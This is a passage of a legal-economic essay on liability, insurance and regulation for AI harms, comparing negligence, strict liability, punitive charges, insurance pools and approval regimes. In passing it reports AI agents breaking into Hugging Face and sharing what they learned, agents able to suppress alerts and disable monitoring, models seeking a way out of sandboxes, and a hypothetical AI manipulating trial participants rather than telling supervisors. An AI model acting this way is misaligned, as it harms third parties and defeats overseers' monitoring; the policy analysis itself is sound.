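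Under the definition based on the developer's intentions, a developer that promises more protection exposes itself to more claims if any failure of a safeguard counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls a similar problem a "perfection tax" and proposes asking whether the safeguard was more dangerous than consumers would expect, given an adequate warning. This test works for customers, but Hugging Face never received a warning. When the victim is a third party, Ramakrishnan's second definition, which is based on society's expectations, is a better guide.

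Weil thinks strict liability would be simpler than negligence, because a court would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan thinks this difficulty is exaggerated, because courts judge careless drivers without understanding their brains, and they could judge a developer by its testing, policies and decision to release.

Ramakrishnan also thinks courts will help victims prove that the carelessness caused the harm. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, went further and wrote that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might be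 less generous about causation under strict liability, because they would have no evidence of carelessness to make them sympathetic to the victim. He admits that this is speculative.

With both changes, negligence would come close to strict liability for obvious malfunctions, except that a developer could still avoid paying by proving it had taken care. Victims would gain much less when a model did something that looked wrong only in hindsight, or when someone misused a model that worked as intended. They would also have to wait for each state's courts to adopt the doctrine.

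### Whether negligence can restrain an activity

Weil's argument about activity levels is the hardest part of his case to answer with better rules of proof. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures will come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In such cases, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. If courts consider only precautions when deciding negligence, they cannot hold the developer liable for the decision to build or release the model.

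Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan accepts that a court would not ask whether a driver should have skipped a scenic detour. He thinks courts don't ask because society tolerates such drives, and that society does not tolerate the release of dangerous AI in the same way.

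He also finds it hard to imagine a developer defending itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did. A jury might decide that the developer therefore shouldn't have released the model. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had tried this defence when a victim sued over a dangerously misbehaving model. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

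These examples show that courts can condemn an activity as negligent when it is much too dangerous, but not that they can stop one that is slightly too dangerous or that people do slightly too often. A jury could find the $0.5 million run careless only if it knew that the run was worth less to the developer than the $1 million of harm it was expected to cause, and only the developer knows what the run was worth. The problem is greater when a developer runs many similar tests. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs. A court could ask whether someone should have checked the internet connection, but it would be unlikely to ask whether 100,000 runs would have been enough. A strictly liable developer would have to consider that, because every additional run would add to its expected damages.

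Weil is therefore right that strict liability controls the amount of activity better, and Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does not excuse every decision to go ahead. The difference between the rules matters more when more risk remains after reasonable care. If good sandboxes remove almost all the danger, extra runs do little harm under either rule, but if researchers do not know how to make the tests safe, most of the danger comes from running them at all.

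Strict liability also rewards research into safety methods that do not yet exist, whereas reasonable care usually requires only established ones. Weil says that Ramakrishnan and his co-authors conceded this advantage in their 2024 article. The advantage matters more for AI than for dynamite, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Ramakrishnan adds in a later article that strict liability may encourage less care than negligence when the damages would exceed everything a developer owns.

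### Products and vicarious liability

Two other kinds of liability fall between negligence and general strict liability. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It can protect bystanders as well as buyers, but it applies only if someone has sold or distributed the product. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If a thief stole a model and used it to attack a hospital, the hospital would also have no products claim against the developer.

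Products liability was designed mainly for consumers, which can work against third parties. Ramakrishnan describes a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by people injured when someone turned its fertiliser into a bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim partly because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. That test ignored the safety expectations of the victims, who were not farmers. Even so, Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability for the most obvious malfunctions, provided negligence remains available for everything else.

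Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrongs, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving of a delivery van. Some scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee. But employers generally aren't liable for wrongs unconnected with the employee's job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation, its user and developer might not be liable either. It can also be hard to decide whether an AI system was careless. The obvious comparison for a diagnostic model is a competent doctor, but that comparison becomes circular once all competent doctors rely on the model.

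The employee analogy does help the stranger with purely financial loss, for which negligence law usually gives no remedy between people who have no special relationship. If an agent tricked the stranger out of $10,000 without damaging any property, the developer might owe nothing even if it had been careless. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by extending the developer's duty of care to acts by its models that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if people did them.

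### Charging more than the ordinary loss

A court that has chosen strict liability must still decide how much the developer should pay. Chen and Hua (2024) study this question in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, using an economic model of partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In the model, the AI can cause ordinary losses to third parties and may also create an extreme risk of harm so large that making the firm pay in full would be impractical. They find that making the firm pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy and make society better off.

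Suppose, for example, that giving a product more autonomy would earn a firm an extra $12 million but add $10 million of expected ordinary losses and $6 million of expected catastrophic harm that the firm would never pay for. If the firm pays only for the ordinary losses, it gains $2 million by adding the autonomy, although the total expected harm is $16 million. If it has to pay 160 per cent of ordinary losses, the extra $6 million makes up for the catastrophic harm it would not pay for. It then expects to pay $16 million, so it leaves the autonomy out.

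In Chen and Hua's model, the higher charge can be worthwhile even if it reduces the firm's research and development. A well-designed liability rule can produce both the right amount of autonomy and the right amount of research, as long as the research reduces the AI's risks in general. Like Weil's proposal for punitive damages, the higher charge for smaller harms is meant to discourage larger ones. The surcharge would do little good if the most dangerous systems rarely had minor accidents.

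The result changes if research reduces only the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that liability then cannot achieve full efficiency, and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better. Higher damages for ordinary accidents give a firm little reason to pay for research that would not prevent any of them. A developer could spend $50 million making a catastrophe less likely and still owe the same damages for every lost booking and copied file.

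## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

A developer that owes more in damages than it owns can pay only what it owns. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how this limit affects people's decisions before an accident. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because nobody can collect more than that. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility could lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

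A company with $100 million has no more reason to prevent an accident that would cost $40 billion than one that would cost $400 million. If it could spend $1 million to turn the larger accident into the smaller one, it would gain nothing by doing so.

The largest developers can easily pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The limit on what a developer can pay matters for smaller companies, and for accidents far worse than any that AI has caused so far.

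### Payment and bans when the money runs out

The earlier model, in which a deployment is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 million to its developer, can include this limit. Suppose the deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do $400 million of harm, so the expected harm is $40 million. A developer with ample funds would expect to pay the full $40 million, but one with only $100 million would expect to pay $10 million, so it would go ahead whenever the deployment was worth more than $10 million to it.

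Call the expected payment *d* and the expected harm *h*, both in millions of dollars. The developer goes ahead in (100 − *d*)/100 of cases, and in those cases the deployment is worth (100 + *d*)/2 on average. The average gain is therefore

(100 − *d*)/100 × [(100 + *d*)/2 − *h*].

A ban produces a gain of 0, so liability does better only if *h* is below (100 + *d*)/2. With *d* at 10, the threshold is 55.

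| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm ($m) | Average gain if the developer can pay in full ($m) | Average gain if it has only $100m ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | 40 | 18 | 13.5 |
| $550m | 55 | 10.1 | 0 |
| $800m | 80 | 2 | −22.5 |
| $2bn | 200 | 0 | −130.5 |

In the first row, liability is still worthwhile even though the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Liability stops the least valuable deployments, and most of the others do more good than harm. By the third row, the developer runs many deployments that it would cancel if it had to pay for all the harm, and a ban is much better than liability.

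When damages fall short because victims do not sue, a court can in principle multiply its awards. Here, larger awards would not help because the developer has no more money to pay them, so the expected payment stays at $10 million however large the harm. For liability to be better than a ban in the third row, the developer would need more than $600 million.

A developer's inability to pay for the full harm also affects the choice between negligence and strict liability. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a developer that takes proper care then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only reduces its chance of having to pay. In the previous section's example, a $2 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 million breach from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Suppose the developer has $45 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $2.25 million if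 it skips the precaution and $2.45 million if it takes it, so it skips it. Under negligence, it still expects to lose $2.25 million if it skips the precaution, but taking it costs only $2 million and removes all liability, so the developer takes it.

That advantage exists only when the developer has between $40 million and $50 million. A developer with less skips the precaution under either rule, and one with more takes it under either. The advantage also depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. At the odds used earlier, victims win about 39 per cent of the time under negligence and 80 per cent under strict liability. A developer under negligence then skips the precaution however rich it is, while a strictly liable one takes it if it has more than $62.5 million.

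### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional or famous characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots harmed their children and contributed to suicides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company was valued at $1 billion in 2023. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company's court papers estimated both its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

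Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offers the company's assets to buyers "free and clear" of claims. A buyer would get the app without the company's debts to people it may have harmed. Those people would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale, which other creditors also want. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that on 2 December the company announced plans to sell the app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026) reports that state attorneys general opposed the sales and, on 3 December, asked the judge to delay the hearing by a week.

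The case only partly illustrates Shavell's problem. The children were users, not third parties, although a third party with a claim would face the same shortage of money. Lawsuits were also not the only cause of the bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed the cost of computing power and AI talent as well as legal expenses, and that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The two sales would cover about five months of those losses. The company had also reached preliminary settlements with five families before the first bankruptcy hearing.

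The bankruptcy is better evidence of how quickly an AI company's assets can disappear. The two sales come to less than a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, and Disney hired most of the remaining employees in September 2026. Engineers, unlike a factory, can leave before creditors arrive. A developer's valuation is therefore a poor guide to what the victims of a serious accident could collect, especially since the accident would drive away staff and customers.

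The families had also sued Google, which joined Character.AI in agreeing to settle several cases. Shavell suggests extending liability in this way to richer parties connected with the one that caused the harm. This reduces risk only if the richer parties can control what that party does. A parent company can order its subsidiary to fix a sandbox, but a pension fund with a few shares can do little except sell them. Making parent companies liable would also stop a rich developer from moving its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary with almost no money.

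### Requiring developers to insure

An insurer can pay for harm that would bankrupt a developer, but the developers most likely to go bankrupt have the least reason to buy insurance. If the injurer in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought full cover for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. He might reasonably decide not to buy it, which is why many countries require drivers to have insurance.

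In a later article, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone with $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. The person has to pay this before starting, so activities worth less than $5,000 no longer go ahead. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would also save $500 in premiums, provided the insurer can see that the risk has fallen.

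Compulsory insurance may make customers less careful if the insurer cannot see how careful they are. The familiar reason is that the insurer pays for their mistakes. Shavell adds that paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Suppose an accident would bankrupt someone with $200,000 even with insurance. After paying a $30,000 premium, they have only $170,000 left to protect.

An insurer could check some of an AI developer's precautions but not others. An inspector can test whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, although Anthropic and its contractor both failed to notice one. It is much harder to tell whether a developer has trained a new model well enough that it will not look for a way out of the sandbox. An insurer that could check only the sandbox would reward developers for building better sandboxes but give them no reason to train the model better.

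The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, so that their own money is at risk. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and is worth $15 million to a third of the companies that might run it and $5 million to the rest. The expected harm is $10 million, so only the companies that gain $15 million should go ahead. If the law requires at least $50 million in assets, the companies that gain $5 million have no reason to run the project, because they would expect to pay at least that much in damages. But the rule also excludes a company that has $20 million and would gain $15 million, which could pay the $10 million premium and proceed under compulsory insurance. For AI, an asset requirement high enough to matter would favour the few largest developers.

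Shavell's analysis also gives a reason to treat third parties differently from customers. Customers who know about a product's dangers will pay less for it, so the seller has a reason to make the product safer even if it could never pay all the damages. Third parties don't influence the price this way. Shavell concludes that insurance and asset requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers.

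### Which insurers would reduce the danger

Insurance can compensate victims without making accidents any rarer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for research into safer methods. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information.

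Trout expects insurance to do the most good where other pressures on a company are weak. The market already punishes ordinary product failures, because customers leave. A company gets no such warning before a rare catastrophe that harms strangers, and people tend to underestimate that risk. He adds that frontier developers are racing for market share, that their founders tend to be overconfident, and that safety research costs a lot at the start while competitors share the benefits. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it.

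Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would make a few major developers insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. If one member caused a disaster, the others would help to pay for it, so they would have a reason to watch each other. A single insurer could also pay for safety research without rival insurers benefiting from it. He would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and that insures nobody else, because victims could still reach only the developer's own money.

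Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the article. His support for the industry is qualified, since he thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be worse than a narrow one and that the right kind of insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene.

Existing insurance policies do not fill the gap. Trout notes that insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks, and that some are wary even of ordinary harm from AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. A developer may still find cover for a moderate data breach, but not for anything close to the worst outcomes.

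### The nuclear insurance pool

The closest precedent for Trout's mutual is the American scheme for nuclear accidents, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and extended in 2024 for another 40 years. The operator of a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, these contributions would add roughly $15 billion. The operators owe almost nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help victims should get.

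The pool has never had to collect those contributions. Private insurance covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million including legal costs. After the accident, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The prospect of paying for each other's accidents gave them a reason to do so, but their reputations and licences were also at stake, so the insurance scheme can explain the decision only in part.

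An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise $3 billion, which the largest could perhaps afford. Developers could inspect each other more easily in a small pool, although they might be reluctant to let competitors see how their best models work.

The cap on liability is harder to defend. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident has been several times what the American pool could raise. The scheme ensures that victims of a moderate accident get paid quickly, but above the cap operators have no more reason to prevent harm than Shavell's utility did. Under an AI scheme with a similar cap, third parties would still bear the largest losses, but because the law limits liability rather than because the developer runs out of money.

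No insurance pool could cover the harm if an AI system killed everyone. Insurers can pay for car crashes because most drivers do not crash in the same year, but in this case every policy would fall due at once. At $10 million per death, 8 billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year.

### Weil's charge for catastrophes that have not happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from uninsurable catastrophes, and proposes making developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

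Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates the incidents Weil has in mind with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a drug that may have extreme side effects. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, and instead of telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part. A court could award the participants damages for their injuries. But a system that deceives people to finish a task might do something far worse if it were more capable and had a more ambitious task, and ordinary damages don't make the developer pay for that risk.

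The calculation is simple if one knows the probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause and *q* the chance of a smaller incident for which a court can award damages. The developer should expect to pay *pL*, but it pays only if the incident happens, so the charge per incident must be

*pL*/*q*.

At $10 million per life, a deployment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected harm of $80 billion. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a related incident that a court can deal with, the charge for that incident has to be $800 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. Few companies in the world could raise that much, and a judgment of that size would destroy the share price they would rely on to raise the money. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, its expected payment would be $10 billion,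 an eighth of the expected harm. Weil's charge is meant to get around the judgment-proof problem, but in this case most developers could not pay the charge either.

The charge is more manageable if smaller incidents are common. A developer whose systems caused 1,000 related incidents for each such gamble would owe $80 million per incident. If each gamble had only a 1 per cent chance of producing a related incident, the charge would be $8 trillion, more than the developer could pay.

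A court would also have to estimate *p* without an accident record. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the charge in the example falls to $8 billion, and if it is one in 10,000, the charge rises to $80 trillion. Opposing experts in the same trial could disagree by that much. Insurers setting a premium for catastrophic risk would face the same uncertainty, but a developer can negotiate with an insurer before deployment, whereas it might not learn a jury's estimate until years afterward.

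### The constitutional limit

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil recognises that his charge would have to apply without malice or recklessness, since a careful developer may still create a catastrophic risk. A legislature could change the rule, and Weil would like this done early, so that developers know about the charge before they make decisions.

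The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and a legislature could not remove those limits. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected punitive damages of $2 million for a repainted car that had lost $4,000 in value. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $5 million, nine times the compensation would be $45 million, while a charge of $800 billion would be 160,000 times the compensation.

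The Supreme Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant might have done when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its intended victim millions. Weil's supporters could cite that case, but the Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Almost all of the punitive damages Weil proposes would be for the deaths of people outside the lawsuit and for deaths that never happened.

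A charge payable to the government would have a better chance if a statute set it as a fee or tax on dangerous deployments. Weil proposes putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Unlike those damages, a fee would not require an incident or a plaintiff, and officials would have to set it before anyone had been hurt.

### Fewer warnings and the same danger

A developer can reduce what it pays under Weil's proposal by making either the catastrophe or the smaller incidents less likely. Preventing the smaller incidents may not make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a court charges $1 billion for each warning incident, and a $20 million filter would cut the chance of one from 10 per cent to 2 per cent by catching crude misbehaviour. The filter saves the developer $80 million in expected damages. If a more capable system could get around the filter, the catastrophe is as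 likely as before, and people have lost most of their chances to notice the danger.

A court that applied the formula exactly would prevent this saving. Because the incident is now five times rarer, the court would raise the charge to $5 billion, and the developer would again expect to pay $100 million. But the court would have to know that the filter had not changed the catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. The larger charge would also be more likely to exceed the developer's assets.

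Weil proposes charging developers most heavily when the measures that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Better control over an agent's goals would probably prevent both the manipulated clinical trial and something worse. A list of forbidden phrases in messages to patients might prevent only the manipulated trial, so a developer that had merely left out the list would owe little extra. The distinction is sensible, but a jury would have to decide which safety methods would work on systems that do not exist yet.

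The charge would also make it more expensive for developers to admit incidents. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare intrusion even though it faced no such charge. A developer that could owe billions would have a strong reason to settle quietly or avoid looking for incidents, so the proposal would need to separately require developers to report incidents and penalize them if they don't.

If a dangerous system causes a catastrophe without any earlier warning, the developer never pays the charge. Weil accepts that liability will not deter enough in that situation. Deterrence depends on what the people running the company expect. A founder who thinks that a failure will be either trivial or total has no reason to fear a charge that applies only to failures in between.

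### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version in *Foom Liability* (2023) that would not require a court to estimate the chance of extinction. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes human control. Hanson lists eight features of that scenario: the system improves itself, acts as an agent, handles a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceives people, undergoes a large change in its values, fights its owner for control, and steals from people other than its owner, and the owner negligently fails to monitor it. Developers would pay more for a harm if more of these features helped to cause it.

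Liability would be strict, and the damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm, *N* is the number of features that contributed to it, and *M* and *F* are numbers that policymakers choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *M* ensures that even a harmless incident costs something.

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and the July break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million. The attackers were agents and took other people's data, so at least two features applied and OpenAI would owe $24 million. OpenAI would owe $48 million if a court also found negligent monitoring. The part above compensation would be $43 million, or 8.6 times the harm, which is perhaps just within the constitutional limit. One more feature would bring the total to $96 million, well past that limit. If all eight features applied, OpenAI would owe about $1.5 billion.

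Courts could apply this more easily than Weil's formula. Juries are used to deciding whether an agent stole data, although they would find it harder to decide whether a system's values had changed. A developer could also estimate its liability in advance and reduce it by giving up a feature, for example by limiting a system to one kind of task.

Because the formula is that simple, the damages may have little to do with the actual risk. Stealing a password counts for as much as a system's rewriting its own code, and the formula gives policymakers no basis for choosing between an *F* of 2 and an *F* of 20. A high *F* would again bankrupt developers. Even with *F* at 2, a developer would owe $128 billion for an incident that did $500 million of harm and had all eight features. Like Weil's charge, the formula also does nothing about a system whose first harm is a catastrophe.

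### Why regulation may do better for extreme risk

Weil and Hanson both use payments for smaller harms to discourage larger ones, and Chen and Hua's model does the same with a surcharge on ordinary losses. All three approaches depend on safety work that reduces both kinds of harm, which is why regulation can perform better in Chen and Hua's model when research reduces only the extreme risk. In the filter example, the developer's spending instead reduces only the smaller harms. What the court can observe after an ordinary accident does not show how much the developer has spent on preventing an extreme one.

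A regulator can require precautions directly. It could make every developer pass a containment test before running a new model, whether the developer had $100 million or $100 billion. The requirement would not depend on a defendant being solvent, a smaller incident happening first, or a court surviving the disaster. Criminal penalties share some of these advantages, because a manager whose company has nothing left to lose may still fear prison. But Shavell points out that imprisonment is costly for society, and it would not deter a manager who expects a failure to kill everyone, since nobody would be left to hold a trial.

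Shavell also saw two weaknesses in regulation. It depends on the agency knowing which precautions work, and a developer that follows the rules still does not pay for the risk that remains. If every test had to meet a containment standard, a developer would still ignore any harm beyond its assets when deciding how many tests to run. A regulator could also limit the number of tests, but it would then have to judge how much testing is worthwhile, which liability was supposed to leave to the developer. Shavell thought the defects of each remedy were a reason to use several together.

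## Stopping a deployment before harm: approval, injunctions and bans

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For most everyday activities, he thought, knowledge and running costs favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation.

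### Shavell's four questions

A company usually understands its own work better than an official does, so the official's rules may forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous. Shavell made an exception for risks that take special expertise to discover, because an agency can pay for research that no single company would do. Frontier developers do have the expertise, and they see test results that nobody else sees, but they may still know too little, as OpenAI learned in July. An agency could also find out things that no single developer knows. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, but an agency that could see them all could look for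 patterns across companies.

The largest developers can pay for the damage from an ordinary break-in, but not for a catastrophe. There is more dispute about whether they would escape a lawsuit. Shavell thought this was likely when harm falls on many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Weil expects harm from AI to be fairly easy to trace. He contrasts this with climate change, where a tax makes more sense than a lawsuit because a factory's carbon dioxide can be measured but not linked to a particular flood. With AI, he thinks it is hard to say how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to say afterwards whose system did the damage. The July attack only partly supports him, because Hugging Face had to learn from OpenAI whose agents were involved.

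Courts cost little when nothing goes wrong, whereas an agency has to inspect even companies that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage of liability is large when there are millions of drivers to watch, but small when, as Ramakrishnan notes, a handful of companies dominate the field and together spend hundreds of billions of dollars. An agency budget of $200 million would be 0.1 per cent of $200 billion. The time developers spent waiting for the agency's decisions would be a bigger drawback than its budget.

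| Shavell's question | What frontier AI favours | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Liability, but weakly | Whether developers know enough, and whether an agency could catch up if it saw their tests |
| Can the developer pay? | Liability for ordinary harm by rich developers, regulation for catastrophes | How likely a catastrophe is |
| Could the developer escape a lawsuit? | Regulation | How often victims can trace the harm |
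| How much does each system cost to run? | Neither clearly | How long approval would take |

One row can outweigh all the others, so it would be a mistake to count how many favor each side. If a catastrophe would cause many times more damage than a developer could pay for, liability gives the developer too little reason to use its superior knowledge. If an assistant takes someone's place in a gym class, the developer can easily pay for the harm, and an approval process would be absurd.

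### Charging for risk or limiting it

An agency can regulate a risky activity by charging for it or by limiting how much of it people do. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that a limit is safer when small errors cause large increases in harm.

Suppose an agency regulates how many hazardous tests a developer runs each month. It expects the 50th test to be worth $50,000 to the developer, and each test to be worth $1,000 less than the one before. But its estimates may all be $20,000 too high or too low, with equal probability. If it limits the developer to 50 tests, the developer runs 50 in either case. If it instead charges $50,000 per test, the developer runs 70 when tests are worth more than the agency expected, and 30 when they are worth less.

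If every test does $50,000 of expected harm, the charge is better by an average of $200,000 a month, because the developer runs extra tests only when they are worth more than the harm. Now suppose staff can watch 30 tests closely, so the first 30 are harmless, but each later test does $2,500 more expected harm than the one before. The 50th test still does $50,000 of harm, but the 70th does $100,000. When the developer runs 20 extra tests, they are worth an average of $60,000 each and do an average of $75,000 of harm each. When it runs 20 too few, it gives up tests worth an average of $40,000 each to avoid an average of $25,000 of harm each. The limit is now better by an average of $300,000 a month.

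Let *b* be the amount by which the value of each further test falls, *h* the amount by which its harm rises, and *σ*² the variance of the agency's error. The average advantage of the charge over the limit is

*σ*²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²).

In thousands of dollars, *σ*² is 400 and *b* is 1, so the advantage is 200 when *h* is 0 and −300 when *h* is 2.5. The charge is better when *b* is larger than *h*, and the limit is better when *h* is larger.

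Nobody has measured *h* for AI agents, but there is some reason to think it is high. OpenAI's agents did so much damage in July partly because they shared what they had learned. If agents cooperate like this, doubling their number could more than double the danger. Starting more agents also doesn't increase the number that staff can supervise.

However, Weitzman compared a limit with a fixed price, and damages vary with the harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to owe $100,000 for the 70th test and would stop well before it. It would run about 56 tests in one case and 44 in the other, which is better than either the charge or the limit achieves. This works only if the developer knows how fast the harm rises and has the money to pay for it.

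Weitzman's argument also doesn't justify a complete ban whenever harm rises steeply. In the example, a ban would prevent 30 harmless tests. A ban makes sense only if even the first test would do more harm than good, as it might if a single test could cause a catastrophe.

### What developers choose to find out

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but he considers any form of liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He argues that society depends on frontier developers to discover and report the dangers of their own systems, and that the threat of being sued gives them a reason to do neither.

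Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that would do $100 million of harm. The developer can find out for $1 million and fix any flaw for another $30 million. Investigating and fixing would cost $7 million on average and prevent $20 million of expected harm. But if the developer doesn't investigate, victims may have only a 30 per cent chance of proving carelessness, so it expects to pay $6 million in damages, which is $1 million less than it would spend on investigating and fixing. It would find it hard to investigate and then leave a flaw unfixed, because the victims' lawyers would eventually read the report describing it.

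Strict liability would remove this reason for not looking if victims could always show which system hurt them, because not looking would then cost the developer $20 million. It would not give the developer a reason to publish what it found. Publishing would help victims trace their losses to the developer's model, and might help criminals exploit the flaw.

Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long accounts of their agents' break-ins, although they must have expected lawsuits, so the desire for a good reputation can outweigh the fear of paying damages. But plaintiffs now use such accounts against the companies. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research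 finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits. A developer could fear such an order as much as damages, so the prospect of an injunction could also discourage disclosure.

An approval system doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because a company that wants approval has a reason to hide bad results from the agency. The agency can run its own tests. Ramakrishnan wants the government, or neutral outside experts, to have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. The law could also protect people who come forward. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could exempt a developer from punitive damages for a danger it reported promptly, while still letting victims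 claim for their actual losses.

Weil would still put liability at the centre of AI governance. He points out that a regulator has to decide in advance how strict to be, whereas a jury decides after a particular system has failed and so knows more about how dangerous it was. He also thinks developers facing liability would adopt most of the worthwhile rules anyway, leaving regulators to argue over rules that might be too strict or too lax.

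The jury knows more, but only because the public has already been exposed to the system. That exposure is acceptable when the first failure is likely to be small. Weil also accepts that developers cannot control some threats. Even a company liable for a stolen model may be unable to keep out another country's intelligence service, so he thinks the government may need to set security rules and help companies meet them.

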